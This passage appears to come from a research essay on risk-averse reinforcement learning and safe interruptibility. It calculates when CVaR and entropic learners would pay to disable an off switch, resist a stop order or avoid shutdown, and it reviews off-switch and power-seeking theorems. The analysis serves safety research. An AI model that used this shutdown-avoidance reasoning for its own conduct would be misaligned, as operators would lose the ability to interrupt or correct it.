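Several rules avoid this problem by changing how the learner reacts to surprises. *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control*, in its 2002 abstract, reports a counterpart of Q-learning for finite Markov chains that converges with probability 1. In the same year Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed a simple rule based on the temporal difference error, the gap between the target and the current estimate:

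δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Ordinary Q-learning adds ηδ to the estimate. Their rule adds η(1 − κ)δ when δ is positive and η(1 + κ)δ when it is negative, with κ between −1 and 1. At κ = 0.8, a negative δ moves the estimate nine times as far as a positive δ of the same size. If the target is 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, the estimate settles at 0.5, where the upward and downward updates balance (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 × 1.8 × 0.5), rather than at the average of 0.9. Statisticians call such a balance point an expectile.

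Shen and colleagues proved convergence for a family of these rules, in which the learner applies a function u to δ before adding it to the estimate. If u is strictly increasing and its slope stays between two positive bounds, the estimates converge with probability 1 to the solution of the corresponding Bellman equation, under the same conditions on learning rates and exploration as ordinary Q-learning. The rule with κ meets the conditions on u. The entropic measure corresponds to u(x) = 1 − exp(−βx), whose slope has no such bounds, so Shen and colleagues truncate u at extreme errors. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) modified the conditions on u to cover the entropic case and functions based on prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses.

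All these rules take the maximum over the learner's own next actions, so overrides affect only how often the learner visits each state and action. A learner that uses any of these rules with the exploration schedule from 2016 is safely interruptible in the repaired sense.

CVaR doesn't belong to the family. Delage explains that a learner can estimate a score by simple regression if the score is "elicitable", meaning that it is the only number that minimises some average penalty. Among the coherent risk measures, which include CVaR, only expectiles are elicitable, so a nested-CVaR learner needs more than a different u.

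One option is to draw several next states for the same state and action. Wang and Delage (2025), in *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-aware MDPs*, use multi-level Monte Carlo to turn such draws into an unbiased estimate. They prove that the resulting Q-learning converges for a broad class of measures that includes CVaR, in tasks that run forever and are scored by their long-run average. Repeated draws usually require a simulator. Their second algorithm doesn't need repeated draws and learns off-policy, but it handles only shortfall measures (the family with the function u). It converged in their experiments, but its convergence is unproved.

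A learner can also count how often each next state followed each executed action and solve the nested equation with the estimated probabilities. Overrides do not bias these counts, because the next state depends on the executed action no matter who chose it. As the counts grow, the estimated probabilities approach the true ones, and the solution approaches the true solution. This argument (again not from a paper) applies to nested CVaR in a finite task with discounting.

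A strongly risk-averse learner may need more samples to reach the point the guarantee describes than any real training run would provide. Bahrami and colleagues study the nested entropic measure with rewards between 0 and 1, and find that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to exp(β/(1 − γ)), apart from factors that grow much more slowly. Earlier lower bounds show that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. At γ = 0.9 the exponential factor is about 22,000 for β = 1 and 485 million for β = 2. Bahrami and colleagues also assume a simulator that can sample any action on request. An interrupted learner may have no such simulator, and the 2016 schedule may let it try an unfavoured action only rarely.

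Distributional learners that choose actions by CVaR use the fixed version of CVaR, building the target from the return distribution of the action with the highest CVaR in the next state. The operator's choice doesn't enter the target, so such a learner has no reason of this kind to avoid overrides. But Rojas and Lee (2024) recount in *Burning RED* that later work showed one well-known method of this type reaches neither the best pre-committed policy nor the best nested one. That method can fail the test even though its target leaves out the operator's choice, because passing requires approaching an optimum.

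Delage and his co-authors have also extended the expectile rule to neural networks. Their method takes the next action from a slowly updated copy of the policy network, not from the record of what happened, so its target excludes overrides too. The convergence theorem Delage presents covers only learners that store their estimates in a table.

### Learning from the executed action

Like ordinary Sarsa, a risk-averse version loses the protection, but it reacts to much rarer interruptions. A new calculation on a variant of Orseau and Armstrong's two-state task shows how much rarer. In state 1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the learner there, while action a gives 1 and leads to state 2. State 2 gives 1, or 0 if the operator overrides the learner, which happens with probability p. Either way, the learner then returns to state 1. The discount factor is 0.5.

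Staying in state 1 forever is worth 1.8, as in the original task. Making one trip to state 2 and then staying is worth

1 + 0.5 × (payment in state 2) + 0.25 × 1.8 = 1.45 + 0.5 × (payment in state 2)

The trip is worthwhile only if the learner scores the uncertain payment above 0.7. If p is the probability of an override, the average payment is 1 − p, which exceeds 0.7 when p is below 0.3. Under CVaR at level α, if p is below α, overrides make up a fraction p/α of the worst outcomes and the score is 1 − p/α. This exceeds 0.7 only if p is below 0.3α, which is 0.03 at α = 0.1.

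| Score applied to the executed next action | Learner avoids state 2 once p exceeds |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.30 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.15 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Expectile rule, κ = 0.8 | 0.045 |
| Entropic, β = 1 | 0.20 |
| Entropic, β = 5 | 0.024 |

If the operator steps in on 5% of visits, the learner that maximises average return keeps going to state 2, while the tail-focused learner with α = 0.1 stops going there. A learner that updates towards its own next action never stops, whether it maximises the average or focuses on the tail.

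A single trip contains only one chance event, so pre-committed CVaR gives the same 0.3α as nested CVaR. The low limit therefore doesn't come from the way nested CVaR compounds caution.

The limits in the table depend on whether the score treats uncertainty about the action as risk. In Shen and colleagues' formulas, ρ applies only to randomness in the next state and the reward, and the values of different actions are averaged using the policy's probabilities. A learner that averaged over executed actions this way would have a limit of 0.3 at every α, but it would need the probability of each override. A learner that updates on one executed action at a time cannot distinguish an override from bad luck, so the lower limits apply.

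The table also applies to Q-learning if the log records attempted actions instead of executed ones, as in the warehouse example. With this logging error, a risk-neutral learner would change its behaviour when overrides reached 30% of visits, and a learner with α = 0.1 would change at 3%.

### When the reward so far matters

Under pre-committed CVaR, the best action can depend on the reward already collected. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, handle this by adding a running total, called the stock, to the state. After each reward r, the stock c becomes (c + r)/γ. A policy that depends only on the state and the stock can maximise CVaR, and they show how to compute one by working backwards with whole distributions of returns instead of averages.

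Overrides do not change the best action for such a learner in a given state with a given stock, because the backward calculation uses the learner's own best actions. But they do change the stock, so an interruption near the beginning of an episode can change how the learner behaves for the rest of it, even if the learner's values are exactly right.

In another invented example, a robot works a morning and an afternoon shift, with no discounting and α = 0.1. The morning job pays 1 for certain. In the afternoon the robot can choose a job that pays 0.5 for certain or one that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. The CVaR of its total pay is 1.5 with the certain job and 1 with the risky one, so it plans to take the certain job. Its target ν in the CVaR formula is then 1.5, and it tries to minimize its average shortfall from that target.

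One morning the operator overrides the robot and it earns nothing. The certain job would now leave it 1 short of the target. The risky job would leave it 0.5 short nine times in ten and 1.5 short otherwise, an average shortfall of 0.6, so the robot takes the risky job. The override made a cautious robot gamble hours later, when the operator may have gone home.

A learner that can no longer reach its target maximises its average reward, because every lost unit of reward adds the same amount to the shortfall. If an override raises its reward past the target, all its options have zero shortfall and it has no reason to prefer any of them. Discounting doesn't make the disturbance fade, because of the division by γ. At γ = 0.9, a reward lost to an override weighs 2.9 times as much ten steps later, relative to the rewards then on offer.

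Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent on the Atari game Pong and got it to aim for different final scores just by changing its stock.

This makes the definition of safe interruptibility ambiguous. A learner that maximises its average can ignore the reward so far, because it adds the same amount to every option. Under pre-committed CVaR that reward matters, so someone has to decide how to compare two policies after an interrupted history. In the example, an uninterrupted robot never reaches the afternoon with nothing, so its initial plan doesn't cover that case. If the target stays at 1.5, the gamble is correct. If the robot judges the worst tenth afresh, the certain job scores 0.5 and the gamble scores 0, so gambling fails the test. If the operator credits the robot with the 1 it would have earned, the certain job is again correct. The last reading seems closest to what an operator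 would want, but it is stricter than the 2016 definition, which requires the learner to disregard future interruptions and takes the effects of past ones on its situation as given.

Interruptions can also affect the learner's plan through the target ν. Suppose somebody sets ν from the returns in the robot's log, and the operator overrode the robot on one morning in ten. The return was 0.5 on those days and 1.5 on the others, so the VaR at α = 0.1 is 0.5. On an ordinary day, a robot with that target has passed it by noon and is indifferent between the afternoon jobs. Computing ν from the learner's own estimates of uninterrupted returns avoids this.

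Methods that score each step separately don't need a stock. Rojas and Lee's algorithm scores steps this way in tasks that run forever, using the CVaR of the reward per step. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value-at-Risk Reinforcement Learning*, do the same for costs and prove that their algorithm converges from a single stream of experience. But their algorithm estimates the VaR from the costs at each step, which overrides would change. The estimate enters the value of every action, so interruptions could affect this learner even though its update, like Q-learning's, uses the value of the best next action.

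The entropic measure avoids the problem. For a reward c already collected and a future return Z, exp(−β(c + Z)) equals exp(−βc) × exp(−βZ). The first factor is the same for every option, so it cannot change the choice. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a convergent Q-learning algorithm for the entropic score of the total reward and for a related tail score, entropic value-at-risk. In both cases the algorithm finds an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. This is probably the best choice at present for someone who wants a risk-averse learner that scores whole episodes and doesn't change its behaviour after an override, provided the update rule takes its maximum over the learner's own actions.

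### Learning only from the worst episodes

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard policy-gradient method for CVaR. The learner runs N episodes, sorts them by return and keeps the worst αN. It then moves its policy in the direction

(1/αN) Σ (Rᵢ − q) Σ ∇ log π(a | s)

where the first sum runs over the episodes it kept, the second over the steps in each one, Rᵢ is the return of an episode and q is the highest return among those kept. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change to the policy that would make action a more likely in state s. Because Rᵢ − q is never positive, the update makes the actions in these episodes less likely, and more so the further the return fell below q.

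Suppose the learner runs 1,000 episodes at α = 0.05, and the 100 in which the operator overrides it have the lowest returns. The learner learns from only the worst 50 episodes, all of them interrupted, so the 900 uninterrupted episodes have no effect on the update. With a risk-neutral policy gradient, interrupted episodes would make up a tenth of the data. In general, if the interrupted episodes are the worst ones and make up a share p of all episodes, they make up min(p/α, 1) of the tail-focused learner's data.

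If the interrupted episodes have different returns, the update makes the learner's actions in the lowest-return ones less likely, including the steps that led up to the override. Safe Sarsa's fix, using the learner's own next action, doesn't apply here because this update uses the return of the whole episode and has no next action to replace. If the log also lists the operator's imposed actions as the policy's own, the update makes those less likely too, and so trains the policy against its operator's corrections.

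If the interrupted episodes all have the same return, the learner learns nothing, because Rᵢ equals q for every episode it keeps and the update is zero. Greenberg and colleagues call a run of identical returns at the bottom of the distribution a tail barrier. They prove that if the barrier is wider than α, the chance of escaping it falls exponentially with the excess width and with the number of episodes per update. With 1,000 episodes and a 10% chance of interruption in each, fewer than one batch in ten million would contain fewer than 50 interrupted episodes.

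Suppose an interrupted episode returns 0, any other episode returns 1, and the learner maximizes CVaR at the 5% level, which is its average return over the worst 5% of episodes. Cutting interruptions from 10% of episodes to 6% leaves CVaR at 0, so the learner has no incentive to make that change. Once interruptions fall below 5%, each further percentage-point cut raises CVaR by 0.2, compared with 0.01 for the average return. A learner that looks indifferent to its off switch in one training run could therefore work hard to avoid it in another where interruptions are slightly rarer.

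To overcome the barrier, Greenberg and colleagues propose starting training at α = 1 (risk-neutral) and lowering α gradually, so that the learner sees successful strategies before it concentrates on the worst episodes. They designed this method for tasks such as a maze where a guard sometimes charges a heavy toll and the learner should find a way around him. If the guard were the operator, the method would help the learner avoid the operator. They also show that distributional methods for CVaR have similar limitations, so using one of those instead of the policy gradient would not necessarily overcome the barrier.

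## When a tail-focused learner would pay to avoid one interruption

When an operator ends the episode, the lost reward enters every learner's estimates, even with off-policy updates. But learners differ in how much return they would give up to prevent the stop. The amounts in this section are new calculations except where a source is named. They assume that a stop can occur at only one point in each episode, because allowing one at every step needs a longer calculation.

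### The price of removing a stop

Suppose a learner gets a return of W if it finishes its task and W − L if the operator stops it, which happens with probability p. The learner can instead give up a return of c in every episode, for instance by spending its first few steps disabling the off switch, and always finish with W − c. The largest c worth giving up is the one at which the two plans score the same.

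A learner that maximises its average scores W − pL if it leaves the switch alone, so it would pay up to pL. Under CVaR at level α, stops fill a share p/α of the worst outcomes if p is below α, as overrides did in the two-state task, and all of them otherwise. The highest price is therefore

min(1, p/α) × L

Suppose finishing gives a return of 10, a stop gives 2, and a stop happens with probability p = 0.1. A learner that maximizes average return would give up at most 0.8 to avoid the stop. A learner with α = 0.2 would give up as much as 4, and one with α = 0.1 as much as 8. The learner with α = 0.1 would therefore accept a return of 2 in every episode to avoid a return of 2 in one episode out of ten, which lowers its average return from 9.2 to 2.

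When the probability p of a stop is below α, the tail-focused learner would give up 1/α times as much reward to avoid the stop as a learner that maximizes average return. When p is above α, it would give up 1/p times as much, so the two amounts are equal when the stop is certain. Once p is below α, making stops rarer lowers both amounts. At p = 0.01, the tail-focused learner with α = 0.1 would give up only 0.8, the same amount as the average-return learner at p = 0.1.

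Under the entropic risk measure, the learner would give up as much as (1/β) log(1 − p + p exp(βL)) in reward to avoid the interruption. In the same example, that is 1.2 at β = 0.1 and 5.7 at β = 1. The entropic score does not scale in proportion to the rewards, so multiplying them all by ten at β = 0.1 raises this amount from 1.2 to 57, or from about a seventh of the loss to nearly three quarters of it.

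These amounts are for precautions, which reduce the learner's reward in every episode. If learners could wait to act until they saw the operator coming, each would give up as much as L in reward, whatever its α. So a tail focus increases the incentive to disable a switch in advance, but not the incentive to disable it once the learner knows that a stop is coming.

The closest published experiment to this trade is the maze with a toll-charging guard used by Greenberg and colleagues. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. The guard watches the short route in one episode out of five, and his toll averages 32 points but varies widely (it follows an exponential distribution). The average loss to tolls on the short route is therefore 6.4 points per crossing. Over the worst 5% of crossings (CVaR at α = 0.05), counting only the toll, the average loss is about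 76 points, because those crossings contain the largest quarter of the tolls. The short route has the best average return, but the long route has the best CVaR, and their modified algorithm learned to take the long one.

### Comparing returns from worst to best

A more general version of the price covers interruptions that change returns in less simple ways. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the definition of CVaR as the average of the value-at-risk over every level from 0 to α. Subtracting a sure cost from every outcome lowers CVaR by exactly that cost, so the highest price for removing the switch is

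(1/α) ∫₀^α [ VaRᵤ(without switch) − VaRᵤ(with switch) ] du

To find how much return each learner would give up to avoid the interruption, we can rank the episodes from worst return to best, once with the switch and once without, and compare the returns at each position. The tail-focused learner would give up the average difference over the worst fraction α of positions, while a learner that maximizes average return would give up the average difference over all of them. In the example, the difference is 8 across the worst tenth and 0 everywhere else.

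If removing the switch never lowers the return at any position, the tail-focused learner would give up at most 1/α times as much return to remove it as the average learner would. It may give up much less, or nothing. When removal lowers the return at some positions, the two learners can disagree about whether the switch is worth having.

### Fewer stops instead of none

Suppose the learner can cut the probability of a stop from 0.4 to 0.2. This is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 to a learner that maximizes average return, but nothing to a learner with α = 0.1, because the worst tenth of its outcomes are all stops either way.

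Cutting the probability of interruption from 0.2 to 0 is again worth 1.6 to the average learner, but 8 to the tail-focused one. If an operator has two independent switches that each stop the learner in 20% of episodes, together they stop it in 36%. Disabling one switch is worth 1.28 to the average learner and nothing to the tail-focused learner with α = 0.1. Disabling both is worth 2.88 to the average learner and 8 to the tail-focused one. A tail-focused learner that tries out one change at a time therefore has no incentive to disable either switch, but one that can plan both steps together does.

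This is the tail barrier again, from the operator's point of view. As a remedy, Luo and Delage propose mixing into the training signal a second estimate of the same tail, built from value-at-risk, which can use every episode instead of only the worst ones. This doesn't change the objective, so the price formula still holds. But a learner trained this way might find the plan that removes both switches when the ordinary method would not.

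### Tasks that cost something at every step

In some tasks, interruption raises the return. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the task takes 20 steps, so finishing returns −20. If the operator stops one episode in ten after step 5, those episodes return −5, and the average rises from −20 to −18.5. CVaR at 0.1 stays at −20, because the worst tenth of episodes all still run to the end.

The average learner would now give up as much as 1.5 in reward to keep the switch, and it would have a reason to make stops more common if it could. The tail-focused learner is indifferent until stops happen in more than 90% of episodes. At 95%, its score rises to −12.5. In a task like this, the average learner is the one with a motive to press its own off switch. People worry less about this problem, but it would still make a machine useless.

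Safe reinforcement learning usually keeps reward and cost separate. The learner maximises its average reward while keeping the cost of an episode within a budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, applied the budget to the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes (the tail cost). In their example, 90 of 100 episodes have zero cost and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each. The average cost is 10, well within the budget of 25, but the tail cost is 100.

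Suppose an operator ends each of the ten high-cost episodes when its cost reaches 25, a step that Tetteh and Fleming do not consider. The tail cost falls to 25, and the policy meets a budget it would otherwise break, so the learner has a reason to leave the switch working. If costs are never negative, ending an episode early cannot add to its cost. A tail limit on cost therefore doesn't raise the price of avoiding a stop above the average learner's pL, and often lowers it. One danger is that the learner may come to rely on the operator to end its bad episodes.

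A policy can also cut its costs by giving up on the task, so Tetteh and Fleming judge tail cost and return together. When they tightened the limits on a simulated robot steering through many hazards, its return fell towards zero while its tail cost stayed above about 130. On simulated running tasks, several methods stayed within the limit without losing return. So a learner under a tail limit may do very little of its task even if nobody stops it, and an operator could mistake this for willingness to be stopped.

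### A stop that prevents something worse

Now suppose the task itself is risky. If the operator doesn't intervene, the learner crashes with probability 0.1 and receives a reward of −20. If it doesn't crash, it finishes and receives 10. Independently, in 10% of episodes, the operator stops the learner before it can finish or crash, and it receives 2.

Without the switch, the average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. With it, the learner finishes 81% of the time, crashes 9% of the time and is stopped the other 10%, for an average of 6.5. A learner that maximizes the average would therefore give up as much as 0.5 in reward to remove the switch. At α = 0.1, the score without the switch is −20, because the worst tenth is all crashes. With the switch, a tenth of those crashes become stops and the score is (0.09 × −20 + 0.01 × 2) / 0.1 = −17.8. The tail-focused learner would give up as much as 2.2 in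 reward to keep the switch.

The result depends heavily on α:

| α | Worth of removing the switch |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 (average) | 0.5 |

At α = 0.05, crashes fill the tail with or without the switch. At α = 0.2, the tail also includes the stops, and the learner would give up five times as much reward to remove the switch as a learner that maximizes average reward would. The incentive to remove the switch changes sign at an α of about 0.13. A learner that leaves its switch alone at α = 0.1 may therefore not do so at 0.15, or in a version of the task with fewer crashes.

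The switch is worth much more when the operator can predict crashes. If the operator stops half of the crashes and interrupts nothing else, keeping the switch is worth 1.1 to the learner that maximizes average return and 11 to the learner with α = 0.1.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, models this kind of informative stop. A robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. The robot is unsure of U, the value of its action to the human, and switching off is worth 0. A human who knows U and acts rationally allows the action when U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, so waiting is worth the larger of U and 0. The paper shows that a robot maximizing expected value therefore has an incentive to keep its off switch.

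The incentive to wait for the human survives a change to CVaR, at least in a weak form. Whatever the value of U, waiting gives at least as much as acting or switching off, so it scores at least as high as either under any measure that never falls when outcomes improve. Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. A learner that maximizes the average scores waiting at 9 and acting at 7. Under CVaR at α = 0.1, acting scores −20, while waiting and switching off both score 0. The tail-focused robot would not bypass the human, but it has no reason to prefer waiting to switching itself off.

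If the robot is sure that U is 10 and the human switches it off by mistake one time in ten, waiting lowers the objective by 1 for the average learner and by the full 10 for the learner with α = 0.1, as in the price formula. *The Off-Switch Game* shows that a robot that knows the utility never gains by waiting. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that an override is only a loss to an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees intervention as outside interference that carries no information. A tail-focused objective makes that loss larger, but it can make the switch more valuable to an agent that learns from the human.

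### Resistance that can fail

The price formula assumes that the learner can give up some reward to make the outcome certain. Suppose instead that the operator has already ordered it to stop. Complying gives a reward of 2 for sure. Resisting gives 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. A learner that maximizes average reward values resisting at 8, so it resists. A tail-focused learner with α = 0.1 considers only the worst tenth of outcomes, which are all 0, so it values resisting at 0 and complies.

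Whether the tail-focused learner keeps complying depends on how well it can resist. If resistance fails with probability f, the average learner resists whenever f is below 0.8. For the tail-focused learner, resisting scores 10 × (1 − f/α) when f is less than α, which beats the 2 from complying only if f is below 0.8α, or 0.08 in the example. At a failure rate of 5%, resisting scores 5, and both learners resist. A weak learner's compliance is poor evidence that a stronger one will comply, even if the two have the same α and the same rewards. Some proposals for risk-averse language models rest on the same comparison between a safe option and a gamble.

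An operator can discourage resistance by making failed attempts worse for the learner. If failure gives a reward of −10 instead of 0, the learner with α = 0.1 resists only when its failure rate is below 4%. The limit for a learner that maximizes average reward also falls, from 80% to 40%. The penalty has this effect only if the learner expects it, either from training or from some other way of predicting it.

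### Where the change in return falls

Each of these results depends on which positions in the ranking change when the learner avoids the stop:

| What the learner considers | Where its returns change | Worth to the average learner | Worth at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a 10% chance of a stop | +8 in the worst 10% | 0.8 | 8 |
| Cutting the chance from 40% to 20% | +8 between the worst 20% and the worst 40% | 1.6 | 0 |
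| Removing a stop that saves costs | −15 in the best 10% | −1.5 | 0 |
| Removing a stop that sometimes prevents a crash | −22 between 9% and 10%, +8 between 10% and 19% | 0.5 | −2.2 |
| Resisting an order to stop | −2 in the worst 20%, +8 in the rest | 6 | −2 |

A tail-focused learner would give up more reward to avoid an interruption than one that maximizes average return when avoiding it raises the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes by more than it raises the average over all episodes. In practice, the interruption must be among the worst outcomes in the task, the learner must be able to bring its probability below α, and the method of avoiding it must rarely fail or at least fail harmlessly. The first condition is not met if crashes are worse than interruptions and common enough to fill the tail. The second may not be met if a robot can only make the stop button harder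 to reach. The third is not met at α = 0.1 if resistance fails harmfully one time in five.

All of these conditions depend on the rest of the task, so the objective alone doesn't determine whether the learner has an incentive to avoid interruption or to preserve it. With the same α, a learner can protect its switch in a dangerous task and disable it in a safe one. This seems awkward, because designers are least likely to look for problems in safe tasks.

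### Deterministic worlds and the theorems on shutdown

If nothing in a task happens by chance and the policy doesn't choose at random, the policy has only one possible return, so its average and its CVaR at every level equal that return. A policy that chooses at random can't score above its best outcome under either objective. The average learner and the tail-focused learner therefore have the same best policies, and any theorem about reward-maximising policies in such a task applies to both. A stop is then either certain or impossible, and both learners would give up as much as L in reward to avoid a certain one.

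The best-known theorems of this kind are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). They concern what the best policies do under most of the reward functions made by shuffling one function's rewards among the states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once to a ghost, or survive and end the game at either a cherry or an apple. If the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, the best ending requires survival in four of the six possible orders.

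Turner and colleagues proved a general result for policies that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. A shutdown state that the agent can't leave is one place it can end up, and there are usually many others, so the best policy avoids shutdown under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. In a deterministic world, the same result holds for a learner that maximises CVaR.

Their theorems also cover random environments, but they assume policies are ranked by average reward. Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to any decision rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, including choosing the worst option or any that is good enough. CVaR is not such a rule, because two gambles with the same average can have different tails. However, another of their lemmas requires only that relabelling the outcomes and their utilities together does not affect the choice,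 which is true of CVaR. The tendency therefore carries over to CVaR for a single choice among gambles over final outcomes, as long as the larger set of options contains relabelled copies of the smaller one.

That last condition can easily fail when outcomes are random. In a variant of the Pac-Man example that appears in neither paper, a surviving player can't choose the fruit and gets the cherry or the apple with equal probability. Survival is now one gamble instead of two sure outcomes, so it no longer contains a copy of the sure death. The average learner prefers survival under two of the six orders, prefers death under two, and is indifferent under two. A learner with α of 0.5 or less scores survival by the worse fruit, so it prefers death under four of the six, whereas it would prefer survival under four if the player could choose the fruit.

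Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent in a new situation where one action is certain to shut it down permanently. They assume that the agent has learned a goal, which is equally likely to be any that fits its behavior in training, and that it cannot reach any state it saw in training from the new situation. They also assume that rewards are never negative and the discount factor is high. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but can repeatedly collect the reward of a state it keeps returning to. If shutdown is best under some goal, swapping the rewards of these two states gives another goal that fits the training equally well and under which shutdown is not best. With n states it can keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 80% if n is 4.

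A state counts towards n only if its expected number of discounted visits exceeds 1. The same proof works for a learner that scores the future by CVaR from the new situation onwards, a case Krakovna and Kramar do not consider, if the CVaR of the number of discounted visits exceeds 1. Suppose the agent reaches a state at the first step with probability 0.9 and at step 30 otherwise, and then stays there. At γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits is 10 after an early arrival and 0.47 after a late one. The average is 9, so the state counts for a learner that maximises the average, but at α = 0.1 the CVaR is 0.47, so it does not count for the tail-focused learner. At γ = 0.99, even the late arrival gives 75 visits, and the state counts for both. The theorem therefore still holds when outcomes are random, but at a given discount factor it may guarantee less about a tail-focused learner.

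The assumption that rewards are never negative excludes tasks in which every step has a cost. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a broader objection to counting reward functions. If designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, the same theorems would suggest that most agents prefer to enter it. If a sophisticated agent would recognise the network as another form of shutdown and value it the same way, the number of states can't determine its behaviour. An agent also acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them, and its training may make most of those versions very unlikely.

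Thorstad's objection applies to the CVaR versions of these theorems as much as to the originals. It doesn't affect the price formula, which uses the returns in a particular task instead of counting reward functions. But applying the formula requires knowing how much return the learner loses when it is stopped in that task, and how that loss compares with everything else that can go wrong.

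## Termination that can strike at any step

In the previous section, a stop could come at only one point in an episode, but an operator with an off switch can usually press it at any time. The simplest model gives every step the same hazard h, the probability that the episode ends there. People often read the discount factor γ as the probability of surviving each step. This reading lets standard reinforcement learning cover the constant-hazard case for a learner that maximises its average return, but it is wrong for a risk-averse learner.

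### Why a discount factor can stand for survival

Suppose an episode survives each step with probability γ, whatever the learner does. The reward at step t arrives only if the episode has survived t times, which has probability γᵗ, so it adds γᵗ times its average size to the average return. Summing over the steps gives

E[ r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … until the stop ] = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Undiscounted rewards in an episode that can end at any step are equivalent to suitably discounted rewards in one that never ends. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) includes a person shutting down a robot among its examples of such termination. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) traces the result back to 1970 and notes that the equivalence holds only in expectation.

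Even for averages, a single discount factor γ can stand in for termination only if the hazard is constant and outside the learner's control. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a single γ may be inaccurate when termination depends on states or actions, as it does with an off switch that the learner can disable. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives each state-action pair its own probability of continuing.

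A constant γ also fails if the learner doesn't know the hazard. Suppose the hazard is either 0.01 or 0.19, with equal probability. The chance of surviving the first step is 0.9, but the chance of surviving ten steps is 0.51, whereas a constant γ of 0.9 would imply 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. A learner that has survived ten steps should conclude that the hazard is probably 0.01, and its expected value is about 0.03. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) uses a gamma distribution over the hazard rate instead, and the resulting discount changes with time.

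### Where the equivalence fails

Su and colleagues show the failure with a task that has one state, one action and a reward of −0.2 per step. In the discounted version, γ is 0.9 and the episode never ends. The other version has no discounting, and the episode continues after each step with probability 0.9.

Both versions have an average return of −2. In the discounted version, the return is −0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −2 in every episode, so any risk measure scores it at −2, and the entropic score does not depend on β. In the version that really ends, some episodes last much longer than others, so the total reward varies and its entropic score falls as β rises. Counting the reward on the last step, that score is −2.7 at β = 0.25 and −6.1 at β = 0.5.

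Su and colleagues also show that the score is finite only when the survival probability times exp(−βr) is below 1. With their numbers, the score is minus infinity once β exceeds about 0.53. Beyond that point, the exponential weight on the losses of long episodes grows faster than those episodes become rarer, which is by a factor of 0.9 per step. The gap between the two versions can therefore be arbitrarily large, even though they have the same average.

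The two versions can also lead to different choices. Suppose a learner can take a reward of 5 now or wait five steps for a reward of 10, with a termination hazard of 0.05 at each step. (This example is not from Su and colleagues.) With γ = 0.95 in place of the hazard, waiting is worth a certain 7.7, so every learner waits, however risk-averse. If episodes really end, waiting still averages 7.7, but the learner gets nothing 23% of the time. Waiting then has a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.1, so a learner that maximizes CVaR at that level takes the 5.

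### What the best policy has to keep track of

The choice between discounting and real termination also affects how complicated the best policy is. Su and colleagues compare six scores:

| Score | Best policy with discounting depends on | Best policy for total reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Current state | Current state |
| Entropic risk measure | State and time step | Current state |
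| Entropic value-at-risk | State and time step | Current state |
| Nested CVaR | Current state | Current state |
| VaR | History | History |
| CVaR of the whole return | History | History |

The total-reward column assumes that every policy eventually reaches the end state. Entropic value-at-risk at level α is the maximum over all β of the entropic score plus (log α)/β. It scales with the rewards, as CVaR does.

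To derive the entropic results, Su and colleagues replace a state's score v with w = −exp(−βv). This makes the equation for a fixed policy linear, with each transition probability multiplied by exp(−βr). The solution is finite only if the product of repeated multiplication by these weighted probabilities shrinks to zero, which in the one-state task is the condition given above. When the best score is finite, some policy that depends only on the current state achieves it, and linear programming can find such a policy. Without discounting, β stays the same at every step, so the learner doesn't need to know the time.

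Earlier results of this kind required rewards to be all positive or all negative. Su and colleagues allow both. This matters for an off switch because a robot may be better off running than stopped in some states and worse off in others.

Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) report in *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* that the best policy for CVaR of the total reward can need memory exponential in the size of the task. They prove that the best policy for the entropic risk measure needs no memory, even when an opponent controls some of the states.

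Nested CVaR has simple policies but can give absurd scores. Su and colleagues consider a reward of −1 per step and a survival probability of at least α at each step. The episode then always continues in the worst fraction α of outcomes, so each step adds another −1 and the score has no lower limit. At α = 0.1 this happens even with a hazard of 0.9, when an episode lasts 1.1 steps on average. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012) derives conditions under which nested scores stay finite, and termination with probability 1 is not enough to meet them.

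### Reducing the hazard, postponing it and removing it

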